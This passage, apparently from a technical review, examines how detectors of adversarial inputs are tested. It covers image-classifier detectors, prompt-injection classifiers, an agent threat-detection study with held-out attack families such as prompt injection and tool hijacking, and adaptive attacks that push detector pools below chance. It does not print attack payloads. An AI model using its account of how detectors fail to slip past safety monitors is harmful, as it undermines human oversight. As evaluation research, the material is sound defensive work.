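| Wide ResNet | 92.5% | 77.0% | 67.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.3% | 78.9% | 38.9% |
| DeiT-Small | 92.5% | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.0% | 88.9% | 83.4% |

The general version and the tuned one have identical scores on FGSM for all four classifiers, so the general version's settings probably come from FGSM. On ResNet-34, those settings reduce AUROC on PGD from 91.5% to 13.1%, even though FGSM and PGD are closely related. A detector can therefore fail on a held-out attack that closely resembles the training attack, depending on the detector and classifier.

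The Mahalanobis averages for the last two classifiers leave out AutoAttack. On the six attacks used to test both methods on ConvNeXt-Tiny, the CLIP detector averages 82.8%, slightly below the general Mahalanobis detector.

The CLIP detector is weakest on CW and DeepFool, where its AUROC ranges from 62.8% to 86.3% depending on the classifier. On the other five attacks, its AUROC is at least 83%. The changes CW and DeepFool make tend to follow edges in the image, while the other attacks add something closer to the noise that many of the prompts describe.

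### Holding out whole families of attacks on agents

In *Structural Representations for Cross-Attack Generalization in AI Agent Threat Detection*, Iyer (2026) runs similar tests on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or a database. The data are 2,500 simulated records of agents at work, half of them malicious. Each test removes one family of attacks from training and measures detection on that family.

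Iyer compares two descriptions of the same records. The conversational description uses 26 tokens for features such as suspicious phrases, tool types and refusals. The structural description uses nine tokens for events such as a user message, a tool call or an error. A third detector learns how much weight to give each description.

| Held-out family | Conversational | Structural | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
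| Social engineering | 78% | 67% | **89%** |
| Prompt injection | 69% | 81% | **83%** |
| Data exfiltration | 46% | **85%** | 62% |
| Tool hijacking | 39% | **85%** | 60% |
| Unknown | 26% | **97%** | 92% |
| None (familiar attacks) | 87% | **93%** | 89% |

(The figures are AUROC. Prompt injection hides instructions in text that the model reads, and tool hijacking redirects a tool to the attacker's ends.)

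The conversational detector loses 9 points on social engineering, 48 on tool hijacking and 61 on the "unknown" family. All three detectors had the same training data, so most of the difference comes from how the records are described, although the combined detector also has about twice as many parameters. According to Iyer, the conversational detector had learned to treat familiar language as safe, which reversed its ranking on the unknown family.

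The structural results are strong, but they may not carry over to real attacks. The nine tokens record that the agent called a tool, but not which tool or with what arguments, so a payment to an attacker can produce the same sequence as an ordinary payment. The high scores must therefore come from broader patterns in the records, such as the number or order of tool calls, and simulated attacks may have distinctive patterns that real ones lack. Iyer acknowledges that attackers could imitate normal patterns and that the method needs testing on real data.

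### Holding out datasets of prompts

Tests of prompt-injection classifiers often hold out a whole dataset instead of a named attack. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activations has an AUROC of 99.6% in cross-validation, where test prompts come from the same datasets as training prompts. It scores 99.7% on the official test sets of those datasets, but 91.2% when the test dataset is left out of training entirely, so a separate test set is not enough if it comes from the same source as the training data. Across the four main models, the gap between cross-validation and held-out datasets ranges from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

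The choice of dataset can matter more than the choice of detector. *Latent Undertow* (2026) applies the same procedure to 29 datasets. The standard deviation of accuracy across held-out datasets is 25 to 30 points, compared with about one point in ordinary cross-validation. Only seven of the 29 datasets contain both harmful and harmless prompts. Each of the other 22 contains only one kind, so a classifier can label its prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset's style. This shortcut disappears when the dataset is held out.

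Leaving out a dataset changes the harmless prompts as well as the attacks, so both the false alarm rate and the miss rate can change. In the image tests, the natural images come from the same collection throughout. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) partly separates the two changes by using several fixed test sets. One pairs new attacks with harmless prompts written to look like attacks, and another has no such lookalikes.

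*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) holds out attack types more directly, by leaving three of them out of training. The classifier, a small language model trained for this task, scores 100.0% accuracy on a random split and 75.5% when the three types are left out. Most but not all of the attacks in the second test belong to those types, so accuracy on those types alone could be lower.

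### How knowledge of the test attack leaks in

Another problem with that study's random split is that about 70% of the test prompts share their first 50 characters with a training prompt, so the classifier may have recognised near-copies. Holding out an attack type removes its examples from the training set, but a tester should still check that the remaining types don't share templates with it.

Leakage can also happen without training on the held-out attack. The CLIP detector's prompts were chosen by hand, based on how well they worked on a validation set. Its rule for combining similarities was chosen on a validation set that contained adversarial images from the seven attacks used for testing. The validation scores for DeiT-Small match the published test scores to the second decimal on all seven attacks, so both probably come from the same images. The chosen rule beats the runner-up by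 only 0.9 points in that validation. The choice of prompts could matter much more, because the similar sentence "A noisy image" hardly separates natural from adversarial images.

Kaul and colleagues compared several neighbourhood sizes for their detector without naming the attacks they used. Increasing the number of local neighbours from eight to ten lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 86.2%. The best accuracy in this comparison is exactly their score on AutoAttack. If they tuned on AutoAttack, which includes the Square Attack, then they had already tuned on the Square Attack before holding it out.

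Features can also carry the designer's knowledge of an attack. Iyer's conversational description has a token for injection phrases, which remains when the prompt-injection examples are removed. FeatureLens reserves DAmageNet for testing in its description of the data, but its results include detectors trained on that dataset. This doesn't invalidate the tests that train on another attack, but it makes it hard to tell which data the developers had seen when they designed the features.

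A tester can prevent most of this by tuning only on the training attacks. With three training attacks, for example, the tester can train on two, choose settings on the third, and repeat until each attack has been the one left out. The tester then uses the final held-out attack only after fixing every setting.

### Why some detectors lose little and others collapse

The small losses mostly occur when the held-out attack leaves the same kind of trace as the training attack. FeatureLens checks for changes in frequencies and brightness, which many pixel attacks produce regardless of the algorithm they use. The response-profile detector does well on attacks related to PGD but less well on attacks that warp the image.

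Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that adversarial and natural images are linearly separable, but it uses a different boundary for each pair of images. It doesn't show that one boundary works for all images, let alone all attacks, so the evidence for transfer across attacks is the measured scores.

HSGL loses about 15 points of AUROC when the attack is new, while NeuroTrace, which also uses the classifier's internal activations, loses none. Relying on the classifier's internals therefore doesn't necessarily make a detector worse on new attacks. The two studies use different classifiers and attacks, so comparing them doesn't show which property of the detectors explains the difference.

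In the worst cases, AUROC falls well below 50%. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 13.1% on PGD, and the conversational detector had 26% on unknown attacks. The attack still shifts these detectors' scores, but in the wrong direction, so attacked inputs tend to look less suspicious than clean ones. The same happened in the two-dimensional example when the test built for attack A was applied to attack C. More data from the original attack wouldn't fix this, because the detector has already learned that attack's direction correctly.

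### Whether any detector is best everywhere

Good transfer is consistent with the theoretical argument that no single detector is best against every attack, because a detector can do well against many attacks even if another can do better on some of them. In the response-profile study, the detector trained on the attack being tested beats the one trained on PGD in 35 of 36 comparisons, usually by a few points.

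A very simple baseline in that study uses only the highest probability that CLIP assigns to any class, and needs no adversarial images. It beats the PGD-trained detector in ten of the 36 comparisons, including all three for CW on Tiny-ImageNet. Against CW on CIFAR10, however, it scores between 66% and 73%, about 20 to 27 points behind the PGD-trained detector.

The CLIP detector compares similarly with a noise estimate based on wavelets, which split an image into coarse and fine detail. On ResNet-34, the noise estimate does better against FGSM, scoring 99.6% to the CLIP detector's 94.7%. Against CW it scores 50.5%, no better than guessing, while the CLIP detector scores 86.3%.

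## What happens when the attacker also targets the detectors

Granese and colleagues assume in both settings that the attacker ignores the detectors, so even the unmatched setting isn't a worst case. An adaptive attacker can look for images that fool the classifier and also pass as natural.

### The pool under adaptive attack

An appendix to the 2024 paper repeats the CIFAR10 tests with adaptive attacks, which target the classifier and either one detector at a time or all four together. Granese and colleagues ran both versions with four weights on the detectors. The table shows the results for a weight of 0.1, generally the most damaging. Each cell gives AUROC followed by FPR at 95% TPR for an $L_\infty$ group.

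| Size | Detectors ignored | Targeted one at a time | Targeted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03125 | 82.3 / 59.7 | 45.3 / 96.2 | 40.2 / 98.0 |
| 0.0625 | 92.0 / 29.6 | 44.3 / 96.2 | 37.9 / 98.0 |
| 0.125 | 88.9 / 40.8 | 48.6 / 90.7 | 38.5 / 95.9 |
| 0.25 | 95.9 / 8.8 | Not reported | 36.5 / 96.4 |
| 0.3125 | 80.0 / 61.1 | 56.6 / 82.0 | 37.2 / 95.3 |
| 0.5 | 94.6 / 9.7 | 62.1 / 81.3 | 36.7 / 96.2 |

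When attacks of size 0.25 target all the detectors together, the pool's AUROC falls from 95.9% to 36.5%. At the largest $L_1$ and $L_2$ budgets, it falls from about 92% to 49%.

An AUROC of 36.5% isn't necessarily worse than guessing, because under the all-or-nothing rule the chance level for 12 attacks lies between about 8% and 50%. FPR at 95% TPR is easier to interpret. A detector that guesses can't flag all 12 attacked versions of an image more often than it flags a single version, so to catch 95% of attacked images it must also flag at least 95% of natural ones. If its 12 guesses per image are independent, it must flag 99.6%. The pool's rates in the last column all fall between these two rates, so at that threshold the pool can't be distinguished from a detector that guesses. When the attacks target one detector at a time, the pool does better than guessing from 0.125 upwards, but it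 still flags more than 80% of natural images.

The true worst-case AUROC may be even lower. At a size of 0.5, the one-at-a-time AUROC drops from 62.1% to 54.9% if the weight is 1 instead of 0.1, and weights between those two might lower it further. Some of the adaptive attacks are also easier to detect than ordinary ones, which shouldn't happen if they are well tuned, because an attacker who knows the detectors can always ignore them. For example, with an $L_1$ budget of 5 and a weight of 10, targeting all the detectors raises the pool's AUROC from 62.1% to 66.3%.

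### Retraining the detectors

Granese and colleagues also retrained the four shallow detectors on adaptive attacks made with PGD. On the $L_\infty$ group at 0.25, the mixture of retrained detectors scores 54.6 / 73.0. Gini, the single detector with the highest AUROC, scores 36.2 / 99.6, and the other three have AUROCs between 26.3% and 35.7%.

This is the paper's best evidence that combining detectors helps against adaptive attacks. An AUROC above 50% is better than guessing for any number of attacks, and the mixture scores 18.4 points higher than its best single detector. But a defender who wants to catch 95% of attacked images would still flag 73% of natural ones. The comparison also doesn't include a plain average of the detectors' outputs, so the gain may come from combining detectors in general rather than from the minimax weights.

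The paper leaves open whether the test attacks target the retrained detectors or the original ones. If they target the originals, the retrained detectors face much the same attacks they were trained on, so the test is a matched one. An adaptive test of a retrained detector needs new attacks against that detector.

### Whether redundancy makes attacks expensive

Granese and colleagues argue that attacking a pool of detectors would take a lot of effort, perhaps a prohibitive amount, because when several detectors cover the same attack strategy, the attacker has to evade all of them. They leave this question to future work and don't report the attacker's computing time or any other measure of effort.

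The results do show that targeting all the detectors together does more damage than targeting them one at a time. In the table, the difference in AUROC grows from 5.1 points at the smallest size to 25.4 at the largest. However, an attacker who may change each input by 0.5 can also choose to change it by only 0.0625, where the one-at-a-time attacks reduce AUROC to 44.3%. The lowest AUROC at any size is 36.5% for attacks on all the detectors together, only about eight points lower. (This comparison is rough, because small attacks fool the classifier on fewer images.)

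The minimax mixture also benefits little from redundant detectors, because its score depends only on the highest and lowest outputs. Adding a detector gives the attacker another chance to reduce the lowest output. A majority vote would benefit more from having several detectors that cover the same attack.

Redundancy also requires detectors that fail on different images. The four shallow detectors use the same ten inputs, architecture and training algorithm, so an attack on one is likely to work on others. Architecture can make a large difference. In *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, attacks made against one detector built on CLIP fooled the other CLIP-based detectors at least 77.6% of the time, but two convolutional detectors at most 5.5% of the time.

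Using different types of model doesn't guarantee this protection, though. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues measured how often attacks on one detector of malicious network traffic also fool others in *A Robust Ensemble Malware Detector Against Powerful Adversaries* (2025). On one dataset, attacks made against a small neural network fooled a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a decision tree 96% of the time each. Attacks made against the decision tree fooled the logistic regression only 4% of the time. A defender therefore has to measure how attacks transfer between detectors in both directions.

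*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) found that combinations of weak defences were not much harder for an informed attacker to beat than their strongest component alone.

### Renewing the pool

A second part of the argument is that the attacker needs up-to-date knowledge, because the defender can always add a detector. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) tests a similar idea on detectors of falsified sensor readings. The defender makes ten variants of a base model, retrains them on different data and combines them by majority vote. The defender also replaces the whole pool at regular intervals.

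Four fixed defences in this study catch none of the adversarial readings when the attacker knows their current settings. Pools and randomised models catch between 72% and 94%, but those attacks were made for an older base model. The comparison shows that attackers do worse with outdated knowledge, but not how a varied pool would do against an attacker who knows its current members.

That knowledge goes out of date faster when the defence changes more. In *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026), also on power grids, detection falls as the attacker collects more measurements, and it falls fastest when the defence uses a strategy that tends to make similar changes each time.

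Renewal takes time for the defender too. Building a pool of ten models for the smallest grid in the 2025 study takes 18 minutes, or 64 minutes if six of the models also train on adversarial examples. Replacing all four shallow detectors would take seven hours on the hardware that Granese and colleagues used.

The defender in this threat model can only add detectors that others have made available, and an attacker may be able to obtain them too.

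### Adaptive tests of single detectors

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, where holding out an attack lowered performance by only a few points, also includes attacks that target the detector. The table gives AUROC averaged over PGD, CW and the flow attack. STL-10 is another dataset of small photographs.

| | CIFAR10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Response profiles, detector ignored | 99.5% | 98.6% |
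| Response profiles, detector targeted | 79.3% | 83.8% |
| Best of four comparison methods, targeted | 69.3% | 75.2% |

The detector still scores about nine or ten points higher than methods that measure distances or densities in CLIP's internal representation. But the study doesn't report how strong the adaptive attacks were or how often they fooled CLIP, so some of the detector's remaining performance may be due to weak attacks. The first two rows also use slightly different versions of CLIP.

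A month later, the same two researchers set a stricter standard in *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026). They write that a credible evaluation should attack each detector directly, check that the changes stay within the limit, and report how often the attacks succeed. In their own tests, at least 96.4% of attacks produced the intended wrong label, and no image exceeded its limit.

The detector is a second classifier, called the verifier. It learns to recover the correct label from images that fool the first classifier and are also hard for the verifier to classify. At test time, the system flags an image if the verifier gives little support to the first classifier's prediction. The table gives AUROC for attacks aimed at each detector.

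| Detector | CIFAR10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's highest probability | 2.7% | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| Energy, a score based on all the logits | 1.9% | 7.0% | 1.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.6% | 16.2% | 11.8% |
| Logistic regression on activations | 3.0% | 8.3% | 37.0% |
| Verifier | 79.1% | 80.8% | 79.9% |

Each test uses a single attack, so the chance level is an AUROC of 50%. The four common detectors score below that, which means they tend to rank attacked images as more natural than untouched ones. Almost all of the verifier's advantage comes from training on adaptive attacks. In one CIFAR10 experiment, removing that training reduced its AUROC from 81.7% to 1.0%. Even with that training, the verifier misses 57% of successful attacks on CIFAR10 when its threshold flags about 5% of natural images.

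An adaptive attack can also be matched or unmatched to the attack used in training, as the verifier's results show. The verifier trained on PGD in $L_\infty$, and its AUROC changes by less than half a point on two other $L_\infty$ procedures. But with a version of CW in $L_2$, about 95% of successful attacks get past it on CIFAR10 and SVHN, compared with 38% on STL-10. On the first two datasets, part of the difference between the $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ results may come from the larger perturbations allowed in $L_2$. The $L_2$ limit is 3.0, while the $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 allows an $L_2$ distance of only 1.74 on CIFAR10.

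### An ensemble trained through a game

Zhuang and colleagues train their detector, NashAE, against a simulated attacker that responds to it. NashAE combines four simple models of network traffic. The defender chooses a weight for each model, and the attacker chooses a weight for each attack on a list. Both sides keep adjusting their weights until neither can gain much by changing its own.

The two sides compete over the attack success rate, measured on attack examples. The game therefore addresses missed attacks directly, unlike the minimax mixture.

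Zhuang and colleagues test NashAE and an earlier ensemble, Omni, against an equal mix of attacks and against a mix that adapts to the detector's results. On CTU13, a dataset of botnet traffic, Omni catches more than 80% of the equal mix but only 22% of the adaptive one. NashAE catches around 80% of the adaptive mix on CTU13 and more than 75% on a second dataset.

The paper's headline improvement of 58 points matches the gap between NashAE and Omni. NashRL, another game-based method, is only 2.5 points behind NashAE on CTU13, although it falls below 60% on the second dataset.

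This attacker is weaker than the one who targets the pool in the 2024 paper, because it has no access to the detector's internals and relies on attacks made for a substitute model. In the paper's formula, the attacker's success is a weighted average over the listed attacks, so its best strategy is to use only the strongest one. Omni's fall from 80% to 22% would fit an ensemble that does well on average but badly against one attack. NashAE's result supports a claim only about the listed attacks.

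### When to run all three tests

A matched test is enough to compare ways of combining detectors, but a claim about unfamiliar attacks also needs an unmatched test. An adaptive test is necessary if an attacker could obtain the detectors, learn about them by submitting inputs, or build good substitutes. Attackers can obtain public ready-made detectors, so a pool of these detectors needs all three tests before anyone calls it secure.

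| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | The system works when its pool contains relevant detectors | Detection of other attacks |
| Unmatched | The system detects these new attacks from an attacker who ignores the detectors | Other new attacks, and attackers who know the detectors |
| Adaptive | The system withstands these attempts, given the attacker's stated knowledge and budget | Stronger or better-tuned attempts |

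Running all three tests also helps to locate a weakness. For $L_\infty$ attacks of size 0.25 on CIFAR10, the pool's AUROC is 96.5% in the matched test, 95.9% in the unmatched test and 36.5% in the adaptive test, so nearly all of the loss comes from targeting the detectors. At 0.3125, the scores are 96.3%, 80.0% and 37.2%, so the pool already has a serious problem in the unmatched test.

Poor detection under an adaptive attack is enough to refute a claim of security, but good detection may only mean that the attack was weak. If Granese and colleagues had tried only a weight of 10 on the detectors, the adaptive AUROC at 0.25 would have been 65.4% instead of 36.5%.

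## Setting the threshold and reporting the difference between settings

FPR at 95% TPR depends on a threshold that most defenders couldn't set. Setting it to catch 95% of attacked images requires examples of the attack, which a defender facing an unknown attack doesn't have.

For attacks of size 0.125 on CIFAR10, the pool's FPR rises from 7.8% in the matched test to 40.8% in the unmatched one. The natural images get the same scores in both tests, so the rise comes entirely from the tester lowering the threshold to catch the harder attacks. A defender who had set the threshold using the matched attacks would still flag 7.8% of natural images, but would catch fewer than 95% of the images attacked in the unmatched test.

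The published figures aren't enough to calculate the catch rate when 7.8% of natural images raise an alarm. An AUROC of 88.9% and an FPR of 40.8% are compatible with any catch rate from zero to just under 95%. If natural and attacked images had normally distributed scores with the same spread, the catch rate would be around 65%.

Per-attack figures have the same problem. The pool's FPR is 0.7% on PGD with the ACE loss and 39.6% on the Square Attack, but these figures come from different thresholds, and a defender can use only one threshold at a time.

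### Fixing the false alarm rate on clean data

A defender who has natural images can choose an acceptable false positive rate, set the threshold to match it, and then measure the catch rate for each attack. (The defender that Granese and colleagues describe has no data at all, so it would first have to collect some natural images or trust a default threshold such as 0.5.)

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tests a detector called SAEgis in this way. SAEgis protects a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations of one of the model's layers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. SAEgis takes the 256 features that respond most strongly to attacked images compared with clean ones, and computes the average number of them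 that are active in each part of a new image. It flags the image if this average exceeds a threshold, chosen so that 2% of a separate set of 100 clean images exceed it. The researchers use adversarial images to help select the features but not to set the threshold.

The in-domain tests use the same kind of images and attack as those used to select the features. The cross-domain tests change the images, for example from everyday photographs to medical scans. The cross-attack tests keep the images but change the attack, from the older SSA-CWA to the newer M-Attack and FOA-Attack. The table shows average results for a version that reads one layer and a version that averages the counts from three layers.

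| Test | One layer, false alarms | One layer, attacks caught | Three layers, false alarms | Three layers, attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 1.7% | 89.9% | 2.2% | 97.0% |
| Cross-domain | 7.5% | 85.3% | 7.8% | 96.2% |
| Cross-attack | 2.0% | 40.7% | 1.3% | 95.8% |

(The study reports precision, the share of alarms that are real, instead of false alarm rates. Each test has 100 clean and 100 adversarial images, so one can be calculated from the other.)

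When only the attack changes, the false alarm rate stays close to its target, and the drop in performance comes entirely from missed attacks. The one-layer version catches 87.3% of M-Attack and FOA-Attack images if the researchers select its features using the same attack, but only 40.7% if they use SSA-CWA.

The false alarm rate can be far from its target when the images come from a new domain. A simpler baseline, which compares an image's activations with the averages for clean and attacked images, also has a target of 2%. In the 12 cross-domain tests, its one-layer version flags 59% of clean images on average, and in two of the tests it flags all of them. The clean images used to set a threshold should therefore come from the domain where the detector will be used.

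There should also be many clean images. If two of 100 exceed the threshold, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 7%. If 200 of 10,000 exceed it, the range narrows to 1.7% to 2.3%.

The three-layer version loses only one percentage point on the new attacks, but the test is easier than it looks. M-Attack and FOA-Attack activate largely the same features, so they are almost a single held-out attack. The researchers also chose the three layers after preliminary tests on FOA-Attack. Another comparison method, PIP, raises exactly two false alarms per 100 clean images in all 27 tests. A threshold set on separate images would be unlikely to give the same rate every time, so PIP's threshold may have been set on the test images.

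### Why AUROC hides a bad threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a detector scores clean images at 0.1 and attacked ones at 0.3, and its threshold is 0.2. On images from a new camera, it scores clean images at 0.6 and attacked ones at 0.8. AUROC is 100% in both cases, but with the new camera the detector flags every image.

AUROC also gives little weight to the low false positive rates that matter most to a defender who can tolerate few false alarms. Rates below 2% contribute at most two percentage points to it. A detector could detect no adversarial examples in that range and still have an AUROC of 98%.

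*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) makes a similar criticism of tests for detectors of unfamiliar inputs. It proposes a measure, the area under the threshold curve, that explicitly penalises poor separation between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

AUROC is still useful alongside a catch rate. If only the catch rate is low, the threshold may be the main problem, as it was for FeatureLens. If both are low, moving the threshold won't help much. In one of the SAEgis cross-attack tests, where the one-layer version catches only 35% of attacks, the counts for clean and attacked images overlap so much that no threshold separates them well.

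### False alarms when attacks are rare

Most of these tests use similar numbers of natural and adversarial images, while in use attacks may be rare. If a share $\pi$ of inputs are attacks, the detector catches a share $t$ of them, and it flags a share $f$ of natural inputs, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

The table applies this to 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. The detector catches 95 of them.

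| False positive rate | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 40.8% (unmatched, size 0.125) | 40,759 | 0.23% |
| 7.8% (matched, size 0.125) | 7,792 | 1.2% |
| 2% | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% |

Even in the matched test, someone checking the pool's alarms would look at about 83 images to find one attack, and in the unmatched test about 430. The pool would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be real, and neither of its published measures shows how many attacks it would catch at that rate.

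The 40.8% row assumes that the defender knows to lower the threshold. If the threshold stays where 7.8% of natural images exceed it, and the detector catches 65% of attacks, about 0.8% of alarms would be real and 35 of the 100 attacks would get through. The defender would miss more attacks when a new attack appeared, but would see no increase in false alarms that could alert them to it.

Precision measured on a balanced test set is especially easy to misread. The three-layer version of SAEgis has an average precision of 97.7% in the in-domain tests. With one attack per 1,000 inputs and the same error rates, its precision would be about 4%.

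### Comparing with a specialist

The simplest way to report how much worse a detector does on an unmatched attack is to subtract its score on that attack from its score on a matched one. But a low score on the unmatched attack may mean that the attack is hard for every detector, including one trained on it. Researchers who study robust classifiers have accounted for this by dividing a classifier's score on an attack by the score of a classifier trained on that attack.

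Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, define Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) for a classifier $M$ and an attack $A$ at six perturbation sizes:

$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the classifier's accuracy under attack. ATA is the best accuracy that a classifier of a fixed design reaches after training on examples of that same attack. A score of 100 means that the classifier does as well overall as the specialists. (Many later papers cite an updated version under the name of Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019).)

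As Kang and colleagues increase the size of the $L_\infty$ attacks used in training from 4 to 32, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, UAR against $L_\infty$ attacks rises from 72.1 to 88.1, but its average over six held-out attacks, including simulated fog and snow, falls from 42.3 to 31.8. A matched test would miss this drop. They advise against training on any of the six, since that would make them matched.

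Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, calculate a separate ratio for every attack $P$ in a set $K$, counting each perturbation size as a different attack. Their competitiveness ratio (CR) has an average and a worst-case form:

$$\text{CR}_{\text{avg}}=100\times\text{mean}_{P\in K}\frac{\text{acc}(P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)},\qquad \text{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\times\min_{P\in K}\frac{\text{acc}(P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}$$

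Here $\text{acc}^*$ is the specialist's accuracy. The choice of formula matters when some sizes are much harder than others. Suppose specialists score 90% on a small attack and 30% on a large one, while the tested classifier scores 81% and 6%. UAR sums the accuracies before dividing, which gives 87/120, or 72.5. The CRs for the two sizes are 90 (81/90) and 20 (6/30), so the average CR, which weights the sizes equally, is 55 and the worst-case CR is 20.

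Dai and colleagues criticise the averaged UAR because it weights every type of attack equally, which could let harder types bias it. This objection seems weak, because UAR already divides by the specialists' accuracy within each type. Their worst-case score is the more useful addition. Dai and colleagues tested 16 robust classifiers, none trained on all the attacks, against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The best average CR was 67.76, but the best worst-case CR was 3.30, so every classifier kept almost none of the specialist's accuracy on at least one attack.

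The three classifiers with the best worst-case scores also had the lowest accuracy on clean images. *Position* (2024), a later paper on resilience to adversarial examples, reports a similar trade-off for a training method that improves robustness to unforeseen attacks. It also notes that researchers know little about which other attacks a given defence will generalise to, so a good ratio on one new attack is weak evidence about the next. For detectors, the trade-off is between catching attacks and raising false alarms, so both sides of the comparison should have the same false alarm rate.

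### The ratio for detectors

For a detector, the natural replacement for accuracy is the catch rate at a fixed false positive rate:

$$R_k=100\times\frac{\text{catch rate on attack } k \text{ without training on it}}{\text{catch rate of a specialist for attack } k}$$

In the SAEgis study, for example, the one-layer version catches 28% of FOA-Attack medical images when its features are selected using SSA-CWA, and 84% when they are selected using FOA-Attack itself. The ratio is 28/84, or 33.3%. With two new attacks and three datasets, each detector has six such ratios.

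| Detector | Average ratio | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Activation baseline, one layer | 49.5 | 3.5 |
| SAEgis, one layer | 46.7 | 33.3 |
| PIP | 91.4 | 75.3 |
| Activation baseline, three layers | 98.4 | 92.6 |
| SAEgis, three layers | 99.0 | 98.0 |

The two one-layer detectors have similar averages, but the baseline catches almost nothing in its worst case, so a report should include both the average and worst-case columns. One of the baseline's ratios is 102, because it catches 88 medical images without seeing the attack and 86 after seeing it. A ratio slightly above 100 may be due to chance, but a ratio well above 100 suggests that the detector that has seen the attack performs poorly.

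A high ratio can also hide a poor detector. A detector that catches 40% of adversarial examples when a specialist catches 50% has a ratio of 80%, and so does one that catches 72% when a specialist catches 90%. Reports should therefore give both catch rates next to the ratio.

AUROC is less suitable for this calculation because random guessing scores 50% on a single attack. In the response-profile study, the detector trained only on PGD has an AUROC of 92.8% on the flow attack, compared with 99.6% for the specialist. The ratio of the two scores is 93%, but it falls to 86% after subtracting 50 points from each. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the chance level to subtract isn't known exactly.

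When the defender uses a pool of detectors, the specialist can be either a single detector trained on the new attack or the original pool with that detector added. The first shows how well the new detector could do by itself. Comparing the pool with and without the new detector shows how much the defender loses by not having it, which is the difference between the two settings. The two results can differ because adding a detector sometimes makes the minimax mixture worse.

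Training one specialist per attack takes the most time. The unmatched CIFAR10 test at 0.125 contains nine attacks that the pool wasn't trained on, and at an hour and 45 minutes per shallow detector, nine specialists would take about 16 hours. Dai and colleagues trained three classifiers per attack and averaged them, or 540 classifiers for their 180 attacks. Later testers can skip this training if they use published reference scores. With the table from Kang and colleagues, calculating UAR for one attack takes six evaluations and no further training. Testers of detectors could share scores in the same way, as long as they used the same classifier, data and false positive rate.

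### A report for one case

The tables below fill in a reporting template for the four-detector pool on CIFAR10, with $L_\infty$ attacks of size 0.125. The detectors were trained on PGD attacks of this size, each with a different loss. Scores are AUROC followed by FPR at 95% TPR, both in percent.

| Attack | Detector trained on it | ACE | KL | FR | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | The one named after the loss | 99.3 / 0.7 | 99.3 / 0.9 | 99.3 / 0.8 | 97.3 / 7.2 |
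| FGSM | None | 99.3 / 3.4 | 99.1 / 4.3 | 99.3 / 2.5 | 99.3 / 2.4 |
| BIM | None | 99.3 / 0.9 | 99.3 / 0.9 | 99.3 / 0.8 | 97.8 / 6.9 |

The thirteenth attack, the Square Attack, doesn't use these losses. No detector trained on it, and the pool scores 91.2 / 39.6.

| | Matched test | Unmatched test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per image | Up to 4, all matched | Up to 13, nine of them unmatched |
| Scoring rule | All-or-nothing | All-or-nothing |
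| Combined score | 96.8 / 7.8 | 88.9 / 40.8 |
| AUROC from guessing | 20% to 50% | 7% to 50% |
| Source of the threshold | The attacks in this test | The attacks in this test |
| Catch rate at a fixed false positive rate | Missing | Missing |
| Ratio to a specialist | Not needed | Missing |
| Real alarms, one attack per 1,000 inputs | 1.2% | 0.23% |
| Repeated runs | None reported | None reported |
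| Claim the evidence allows | The pool ranks most PGD images of this size above natural ones | The pool ranks FGSM and BIM images about as well as PGD images, but Square Attack images less well |

The evidence doesn't support a claim that the pool catches 95% of unknown attacks at any stated false alarm rate. It also doesn't show that a new attack generally lowers AUROC by eight points, because the Square Attack causes most of that drop and the number of attacks also changes. A claim about attackers who target the detectors would need a third column for the adaptive test.

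The researchers could add the missing catch rates with little extra work if they have kept the pool's scores. They could set a 2% threshold on half of the natural test images, check the false alarm rate on the other half, and count the images caught for each attack.

### Signs of an overstated evaluation

A reader can often spot an overstated result without rerunning anything. These signs should prompt a closer look:

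- The conclusion mentions unknown attacks, but the detector trained on every attack in the results.
- The main result is an improvement of "up to" so many points, with no scores for individual attacks. One attack may account for all of it, as the Square Attack does for the pool's largest lead over NSS.
- The evaluation treats the number of attacks as a measure of variety, although many of them are close relatives.
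- Every attack has its own threshold, but the text describes the results as if one detector could achieve them all at once.
- The only measures are accuracy or precision on equal numbers of natural and attacked inputs.
- The threshold comes from clean data, but the report doesn't give the number of clean images or the false alarm rate on new ones.
- An average over attacks appears without the worst result.
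- The matched and unmatched tests use different images, numbers of attacks or scoring rules, and the report attributes the whole difference to unfamiliar attacks.
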